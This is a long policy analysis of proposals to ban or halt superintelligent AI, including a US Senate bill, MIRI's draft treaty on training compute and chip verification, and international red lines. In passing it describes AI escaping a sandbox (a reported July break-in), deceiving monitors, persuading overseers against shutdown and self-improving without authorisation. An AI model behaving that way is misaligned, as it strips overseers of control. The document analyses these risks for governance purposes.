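Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement,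 in which AI designs and builds better AI, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

### The argument from irreversibility

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the 2025 Statement, makes the case for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for a defence think tank. With Sanders's point about competition added, the argument runs roughly as follows:

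1. If people lost control of a superintelligent system, they might never regain it, and everyone could die.
2. Nobody knows of a safeguard that would hold against a system much more capable than the people who designed the safeguard.
3. Companies and countries that are competing will not stop by themselves.
4. Governments should therefore forbid everyone to build such a system, at least until the second premise is no longer true.

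If the first premise holds, layered safeguards lose much of their appeal, because engineers improve layers by studying failures and can't study one that nobody survives. Browne contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which cannot improve or copy themselves or resist being shut down. Even with those weapons under human command, the world has avoided catastrophe partly by luck. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Browne points out that today's leading AI scientists offer no such reassurance.

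For the same reason, Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", an accident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough to survive. Waiting is reasonable only if the next accident is also small enough to survive.

The second premise amounts to a claim about common-cause failure. If a system is intelligent enough to find a flaw in its sandbox, deceive its monitors and talk its overseers out of shutting it down, then its intelligence defeats all three safeguards, and adding a fourth would help very little. The July break-in modestly supports this premise, since models well short of superintelligence got out of their sandbox.

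However, the premise reflects current knowledge, which could change. Many researchers hope to advance in small steps, using each generation of models to supervise a slightly stronger one. If that works, humans will never have to control a system far beyond them without help. It may not work if capabilities jump suddenly or the models collude, two of the conditions for failure that Dung and Mai list. The premise is plausible, but it supports a ban that can end, as the Statement's would, better than a permanent one.

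To support the third premise, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology advanced beyond their safeguards, and says none of them took meaningful steps to act on those promises. It overlooks OpenAI's decision in August to pause some of its most advanced training, but that pause lasted two weeks, so it supports the premise more than it undermines it.

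The conclusion still follows only if enough developers obey the ban, including those in other countries, and the risk it removes outweighs its drawbacks. It must also be clear what the ban forbids.

### Defining something that does not exist yet

A legislature can define superintelligence by its effects or by its abilities. The bill's second definition is close to a definition by effects, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. An inspector could be sure that a system met the definition only after it had been built and had shown what it could do. Regulators can apply a definition by ability earlier, because testers can measure, for example, whether a model writes working attack code. But abilities develop gradually, and existing systems already have some of the abilities that lead toward superintelligence.

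GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day Sanders announced the bill, shows how much the wording matters. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term that usually means AI equal to human reasoning. Under the September summary, which used the phrase "match or exceed", a prosecutor could have cited Brockman's remark as evidence that Astra was illegal.

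To be covered by the bill as introduced, a system must beat humans in most domains, and it is less clear whether Astra does. The prosecution could compare Astra with an average adult and the defence could compare it with the best specialist in each field, so they might reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Nothing suggests that Astra meets the second definition.

But the list of precursors would almost certainly cover Astra, because it includes hacking and OpenAI has designated Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Schlangen's main objection in Reason is that the sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies are developing now.

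The evidence on AI research supports that reading. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's contribution to the work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision. Schlangen allows that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no threshold.

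A company could train a system only to run AI experiments and invent better training methods. Training might take 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the amount that would bring it under the pause. The system would lack knowledge of law and medicine and write poor essays, so it wouldn't beat humans in most domains, and it couldn't plan a takeover. But if the company ran 100,000 copies, they could design a successor within six months that meets both definitions of superintelligence. GovAI describes a similar mechanism, in which automation could add the equivalent of millions of people to the mere thousands who now work on frontier AI research.

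Only the precursor clause would make this system illegal before it produced its successor. Congress could answer Reason's complaint by deleting the clause, but the bill would then miss one of the most likely routes to superintelligence. If the clause stays, the bill forbids Astra. The sponsors may be content with that, since they want advanced development to stop anyway, but then the bill bans much of today's frontier AI, and they should defend it on those terms.

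The precursor clause also conflicts with the rest of the bill. Advanced development is supposed to resume under federal charters once the department has written its rules. If most advanced models can hack or speed up research, the department could charter very few of them. A developer could try to remove the forbidden ability, but models use the same skill to find flaws in their users' software and in other people's.

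### Narrower definitions and proxies

A narrower bill could ban only the last step, recursive self-improvement. Schlangen notes that the current bill mentions the term once and never defines it. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it for research that AI has automated so fully that no human intervention is needed. A bill with that definition would leave Astra and Claude legal, because people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It would also be easy to evade, because a company could keep one employee to approve whatever the models proposed, much as a European police force might add a trivial fact to a profile to escape the ban on crime prediction.

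The definition could also be based on the speed of progress. Anthropic's own policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets when capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. That is more exact than "greatly accelerate", although a regulator could check it only with the company's internal data. In November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that it already has. Even with this more exact definition, the ban would therefore take effect at about the present level of AI, or slightly below it.

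Training compute is easier to measure than any of these, but legislators disagree about where to set the threshold. A 2025 Senate bill summarised by Congress Docket classes a system as advanced only above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure that Sanders and Casar chose. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to their pause but exempt under the other bill. The right threshold also changes over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year (an illustrative rate), a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed limit would miss systems as capable as those it once covered.

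Sanders had already tried a physical proxy in a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, which would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Compliance would be easy to check because building sites are visible. But the bill would also stop data centres meant for purposes unrelated to superintelligence, and companies could keep training models in existing ones.

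A proxy works best when it triggers a test of a system's abilities. The Sanders bill has both a proxy and tests, but it bans every ability on its precursor list that the tests find. It could have required safeguards for some of those abilities and banned only the others. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to this approach because it would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow without first agreeing on what superintelligence is.

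### Lost benefits

A ban on superintelligence would also block its potential benefits, the largest of which is probably in medicine. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths and a ban delayed it by ten years, the delay would lead to about 200 million preventable deaths. If ten more years of safety research cut the chance of human extinction by 2.5 percentage points, the ban would save 200 million of the eight billion people now alive, on average. With any larger reduction, the ban would save more lives than are lost to the delay, and counting future generations would strengthen the case for it.

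Nobody knows the real numbers, and that comparison assumes the research gets done. The bill could hinder it, because safety researchers need to study models that deceive people or speed up AI research, and the bill would forbid anyone from possessing such models.

Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring. Many of the benefits may not require superintelligence. A specialised system that designs drugs would usually remain legal under the main definitions. But the precursor list weakens this reply too, because a model good at designing medicines may also be able to help design a chemical weapon.

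### Rivals abroad

The most common objection in Washington is that other countries would keep developing superintelligence if the United States stopped. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause unless other countries agree to one.

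Sanders thinks Trump could negotiate an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, much as Ronald Reagan, a conservative, negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, during the Cold War. The bill would require the new department, with the State Department's help, to seek international agreements. Sanders and Casar's summary also lists export controls as a way to prevent superintelligence from being developed in other countries. But the American pause would start immediately, while a treaty could take years.

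Browne replies more convincingly that no government has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so all of them could in principle agree to a prohibition. This holds if superintelligence cannot be controlled, as the second premise of the argument for a ban states, because the country that builds it first would then gain nothing. But if it can be controlled, the first country to build it might dominate all the others, which gives each government a reason to cheat. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about whether control is possible. Trump's claim of a large lead, if true, also helps the case for a ban, since a country far ahead has time to pause while it negotiates.

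### The power to enforce

Any strict ban gives officials powers they could abuse, and this bill's list of precursors makes abuse easier. If most leading models already break the law, the government can choose which developer to prosecute, and a President could use the threat of prosecution against a critic.

The government might also want the forbidden technology for itself. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop superintelligence, but American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute doesn't include the federal government unless Congress makes that clear. A ban that stopped companies but not the military would worsen the concentration of power.

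Sanders replies that power is already too concentrated in "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" who are unelected and write their own rules. Casar adds that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. These are good reasons for public control over the companies, but they support a licensing law with published criteria and appeals equally well. Neither is evidence that officials would use the larger powers of a ban fairly.

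### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the approach altogether. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also distinguish intelligence from power. In their view, a very capable system can do harm only if people give it the access and authority to act, so people can keep control by limiting its permissions, auditing it and building in ways to stop it.

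Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this that governments should prepare to absorb harm rather than try to keep the technology from spreading. Restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave a few companies in charge. Once a restricted model leaks or a rival builds its own, a society that relied on restriction has no other defences ready. Resilience means having those defences in place already. For example, email providers can block phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and competition between many developers, including those that publish their models' weights.

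The argument for layered safeguards is persuasive about misuse and ordinary accidents, and some of the measures would be worth having even under a ban, because some people will evade it. The July break-in fits this argument fairly well, since the models did limited damage, Hugging Face recovered, and OpenAI rewrote its rules.

Supporters of a ban reply that society can be resilient only if it survives the failure and has time to adapt. Cotra writes that if the acceleration METR estimates compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. GovAI thinks an intelligence explosion could compress years of progress into months, though it lists obstacles that might prevent one, such as diminishing returns to research. If progress became that fast inside a few companies, slow adoption elsewhere would give much less protection.

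Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote in November 2025 with three forecasters who expect much faster change, both sides agreed that AI far stronger than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with supporters of a ban, mainly about how likely such a jump is and whether a government that saw one beginning would have time to stop it.

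## A draft treaty limiting AI training, and how it would be checked

A ban in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafts a treaty meant to reach every country. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but did not enforce the ban abroad, they estimate that someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

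Like the sponsors of the American bill, they think nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The halt they propose would last until researchers know how, which could take decades. They offer the draft treaty as an example for negotiators and say its numbers are guesses.

### What the draft would ban and what it would monitor

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the treaty would treat anyone who trained a model above its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, and inspectors would only have to count the operations used in training.

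| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

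The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect ordinary households.

The 10²⁴ limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and many had published the weights. Nobody could recall those copies, so the draft lets people keep using them and limits how much anyone may improve them. The treaty's technical staff could also authorise larger training runs for purposes they judged safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

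Under the draft treaty, a French company that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations (about six days' work for 1,000 H100s) would have to show the treaty's staff its code and training data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. During training, the staff could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if the model's abilities worried them.

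Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register of the chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. The deadline looks unrealistic, since the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips would last about two years according to an appendix to the draft. Most of the world's computing power is in much larger sites, which authorities would start monitoring within ten days, according to the same appendix.

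### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would keep the registers, coordinate monitoring and propose new thresholds. Its director-general could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

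Other countries could sign but would have no vote, and the Council could amend the treaty without them. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two countries lead in AI and that a small council can act quickly, though they would let the Council grow. France or India might still hesitate to accept limits that two other governments could rewrite.

The veto creates a more serious problem. Challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, are modelled on the chemical weapons treaty and need the Council's consensus. If the United States suspected China of hiding a data centre, China could veto the visit, and the United States could do the same for a site of its own. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty.

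The draft partly makes up for this by having both governments run their own checks through their intelligence agencies, and by giving both everything the technical body learns. But challenge inspections would mainly work against other countries, so if one of the two cheated outside its declared facilities, the other would have to rely on satellites, spies and its own power to retaliate.

### Tracing chips from factory to data centre

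The draft focuses on hardware because software is easy to copy and hide, while the most advanced AI chips come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Dutch company ASML makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and three companies make the specialised memory.

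Inspectors at those plants would record each new chip, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm its arrival at a declared data centre. Moving it later would require 14 days' notice and approval. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think these controls could work today, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. Thieves could still divert some chips in transit. The controls also need Taiwan's cooperation, but China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The draft suggests a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

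Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. Smuggling accounts for some of the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

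Chips that reported their own location would help, but current chips lack the necessary firmware, and owners could refuse to install it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a capable government. In 2026 the world was therefore close to being able to track new chips but much further from a full inventory of old ones.

### Finding undeclared sites

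A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts of power, nearly all of which turns into heat, so it needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that identifies data centres from satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones.

A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity.

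A government could also hide a large site, for instance inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses enormous amounts of power, so the draft would have inspectors visit smelters. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. As of 2026, then, satellites could find large undisguised sites, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better than the public research suggests.

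### Inspecting the sites

Declared sites would have inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. Both are already used to monitor nuclear sites. The American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide.

The host country would have to let a challenge inspection team into a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The site's operators probably couldn't remove thousands of chips unseen in a day, but they could delete a forbidden model and start a permitted job in its place.

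The draft also limits these visits to 20 a year in any one country. If a country had, for example, 2,000 buildings that could hold a small cluster, inspectors could visit 1% of them a year. They could confirm a good tip but not search for sites without one. The techniques were ready in 2026, but nobody had set up the organisation to use them.

### Checking what the chips are computing

Finding a cluster does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a legal one. One way to address this is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model), so slow connections allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. This works for 2025 methods, but researchers could get around it by inventing ways to train over slow connections.

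Inspectors could also have the operator declare every job, then rerun a sample to see whether the results match. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device to support such checks:

1. The device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. It computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, of all the data that passes and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors.
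3. The operator stores the original data.
4. The inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where the computation can run again without exposing company secrets.

If an operator misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would catch at least one false record about 96% of the time (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96). The device also scrambles the timing and unused parts of messages, where an operator could hide a signal.

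The device makes it hard to send the results of a secret job out through the cables, but does not stop the job from running. Someone could still carry the results out on a disk or send them by hidden radio unless guards watched the building. In mid-2026 the device was only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues thought a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose auditing companies' own logs of how they use their chips. They say their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown if companies tried to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had moved most of its computing away from research, but not for MIRI's treaty, because 6% of a company's 100,000 H100s is 6,000 chips, which could reach the 10²⁴ limit in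 about two days.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about monitoring built into chips or attached to them. They see plausible solutions to every problem they identified, but expect that cheaters could get around these methods until engineers have built better versions and tested them by attacking them.

Because the monitoring technology is unreliable, the draft treaty calls for switching off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Shutting down a known site is dependable, since someone can cut its power. But the weaker the monitoring is, the more chips must be switched off and can no longer do useful work.

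Inference is becoming a greater problem than training. In 2025, when models did not seem capable of doing much AI research by themselves, Scher and colleagues warned that monitoring could become harder or even impossible if capabilities kept growing before a treaty took effect. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, which suggests that this has begun to happen. Inspectors would now have to know whether a permitted model was helping a biologist or designing its successor.

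### Protecting whistleblowers

An engineer at a secret site may know about violations that satellites cannot detect. The draft treaty would provide confidential channels for reporting violations, cancel any contract that bars people from reporting them, and forbid governments and employers to retaliate against those who do. Other countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

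Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. Their effectiveness is less certain, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%. For a team of 20, it would be about 18%. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff, telling each of them little, and keeping their relatives in the country, where offers of asylum could not reach them.

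Whistleblowers are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe as largely independent. The layers are likely to be independent when a company cheats and its government wants to catch it. But if the government itself cheats, it may control the inspectors' access, the electricity records, the data centre's staff and the police who investigate leaks, and most of the layers could then fail for the same reason. Foreign intelligence and satellites are the main exceptions, which is a good reason for the draft to have both leading countries keep their own.

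### How the threshold shrinks

All of this checking assumes that a dangerous model takes a large amount of computing to train, but that amount keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement in algorithms at about sixfold a year. If a result takes C operations today, then after t years it takes

C ÷ 6ᵗ

If the number of operations needed for a given result falls by a factor of six each year, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴, a hundredth as many, in about two and a half years. The draft uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which would make it about four years.

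The next table applies the draft's assumptions about chip speed to show what this does to inspections.

| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁴ operations | How visible the site is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12 days | 3 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 4 months | 1 day | Satellites usually find it |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 12 days | Resembles other buildings |
| 100 | 32 years | 4 months | Fits in a container |
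| 16 | 200 years | 2 years | Size of a well-funded university lab's cluster |

Today, completing a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in four months takes 10,000 chips, and satellites would probably spot the building housing them. In two and a half years, getting the same result in the same time would take only 100 chips, which would fit in a container.

The draft's limit also weakens as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations in November 2026 could achieve what took 6 × 10²⁴ when MIRI published the draft. That is twice what DeepSeek-V3 used, so a run that the treaty allows could now produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent.

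Leading models also use less computing than many people had assumed. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in early December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" of the models.

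The disclosure weakens the case for looser proposals more than the case for MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposals, two of which would ban training only above 10²⁷ operations, though both would require a licence above 10²⁵. Most of the 2026 Claude models used at most a tenth of the operations that would trigger the ban. MIRI's limit is a thousand times lower than the 10²⁷ threshold and would probably have stopped all of them.

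Limits on pretraining loss might last longer. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that companies set common limits on it. A better algorithm improves the score, so the limit would not go out of date in the same way. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out that the score does not reflect gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still make a model much more capable.

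### Why the draft restricts research

The treaty could lower its limits every year to offset better algorithms. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to fewer than three chips after one year and to less than half a chip after two. Half an H100 has about the power of a few home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say it would be wrong to try.

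They conclude that the treaty must slow the improvement itself. The draft would restrict research into:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI;
- training spread over many small sites;
- the manufacture of AI chips; and
- the design of faster or more efficient ones.

Chips are on the list because the computing power a dollar buys is estimated to grow about 1.3-fold a year (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). If algorithms also become six times more efficient each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost under $2 million in two years.

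Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery after the treaty took effect could make its limits obsolete before anyone could change them.

The technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must forbid. Nobody could fund, teach or publish forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 AI researchers. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

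The restrictions on research are the weakest part of the draft. A few people with ordinary computers can work on a new algorithm, and Scher and colleagues admit that small efforts might escape notice. American courts might also strike down a ban on publishing. The draft's closest precedent is a 1946 law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether that law violates free speech. Interviews with 5,000 people also reveal less when AI models do much of the research.

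Still, the limits on chips and research support each other. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers must test new algorithms by training models with them. A developer confined to 16 chips would struggle to find out which of its ideas worked at scale. The research ban could be useful even if it only slowed progress. If it cut the annual improvement from sixfold to 1.5-fold (an illustrative figure), the hundredfold fall would take more than eleven years.

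### Would the United States and China join?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025. Cankaya and colleagues quote Vice President JD Vance, who said that year that he did not know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. The draft would also disadvantage the United States more than China in one respect, because the United States would give up its lead.

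MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss, and that a treaty text should be ready when it does. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes smaller steps that the two governments could take first. They would promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, set up secure communication channels, and warn each other before major training runs. They would also test ways to verify limits on training before agreeing to any. This approach is more realistic than signing the full text at once, but the delay would make inspections much harder. If the computing needed for a given model falls sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 200 during three years of confidence-building.

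Any other country that stayed out of the treaty would benefit from the restraint of those that joined. Its companies could keep improving their models while the leaders paused, and might eventually sell services that nobody else was allowed to build.

The draft is designed to penalize countries that don't join. Only members could buy AI chips or chipmaking machines, and members could keep running existing models under supervision. A country outside the treaty would have only the chips it already owned, which usually last just a few years. These terms would probably persuade a small country that imports its chips. They would work less well on China, which is building its own supply chain, and not at all on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The treaty cannot begin until both countries join, but they could then pressure almost everyone else to do so.

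### Whether enforcement could cause a war

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. If that failed, or if time was short, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. These actions could target countries that never signed the treaty.

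The draft sets conditions on such attacks. A government would need credible evidence, would have to limit harm to civilians, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow another government. The attacking government would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and other members would promise not to retaliate if it met the conditions.

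A country that had not signed would have made no such promise. The draft cites the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that training a model is an armed attack. Scher and colleagues point to precedents, including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. These show that governments do use force in this way, but they are much weaker evidence that a nuclear power would tolerate it. No country bombed North Korea to end its weapons programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft acknowledges that the consequences North Korea faced were not enough to stop it.

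Training can finish quickly, which makes the danger worse. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, the chips could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 12 days. Even if the Council decided instantly, the accused government could take more than six of those days to explain itself and open the site to inspectors. The other governments would then have less than a week to decide whether to launch a military strike, without knowing whether the run would produce a dangerous model.

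Scher and colleagues reply that governments that understood the threat from AI would consider using force with or without a treaty. They argue that setting out the rules in advance would make the threat of force clearer, so that force is less likely to be needed, and that the conditions on its use would discourage abuse. This is plausible for a small country considering a secret project, but between the United States and China the threat of force is either not credible or extremely dangerous.

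The draft's commentary mentions safer alternatives that the treaty itself omits. Each country could install switches in its clusters that let the other country disable them permanently. Chips could also require regular approval from several governments to keep working, which would let the others shut them down without an attack. Destroying the existing chips and the factories would be more drastic, but a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues rejected that option to preserve the benefits of current AI, accepting that keeping the chips leaves less time to respond.

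A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but first it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it later worked towards superintelligence. The right to withdraw is therefore much narrower than in most arms control treaties, and a government might refuse to join for that reason alone.

### Whether surveillance would become permanent

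The treaty has no end date, and its inspectors would watch data centres, chip factories and researchers for as long as the halt lasted. Governments could misuse that access. A list of everyone who understands advanced AI, with their employers and interview records, would help an authoritarian state control its scientists. Inspectors could also steal commercial or military secrets.

Scher and colleagues accept that some of their measures could serve authoritarian ends, but they think the present course is worse. They write that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. To limit abuse, they would keep powers narrow, operate openly and share control among several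 countries.

The comparison with a superintelligent dictatorship is fair only if the treaty would prevent one, and whether it would depends on the verification problems described above. The precedents are also less reassuring than Scher and colleagues suggest, because existing surveillance has led to abuse. Their stronger point is that with a limit of 16 chips, inspectors would have no reason to look at ordinary people's computers. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend confining verification to large-scale computing, and requiring several parties to approve any use of monitoring devices that can also shut chips down.

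That protection lasts only as long as dangerous training needs many chips. If the research ban failed and algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, governments would have to either inspect home computers or give up the limit, a choice Scher and colleagues wanted to avoid.

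## International red lines for AI and the record of weapons bans

An agreement that banned only certain uses and behaviours of AI would need much less surveillance than MIRI's limit on training, and more governments might accept it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for such an agreement by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign, which began on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly.

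The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate. Some supporters, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton, work for companies that the red lines would bind. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation.

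The supporters have not committed to any particular red line. The organisers leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats and offer only examples. The uses they suggest forbidding include letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, killing people with weapons that no human meaningfully controls, mass surveillance, social scoring, and passing off a chatbot as a person. The AI behaviours they suggest forbidding include helping to develop weapons of mass destruction and continuing to run after people have lost control of the system and tried to shut it down.

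Another proposed red line concerns AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". If the line covers only unauthorised self-improvement, a company could let its models design their successors as long as a manager approved. If it covers any system that could improve itself without approval, it might outlaw many current models. The campaign has not chosen between these readings, so diplomats would have to.

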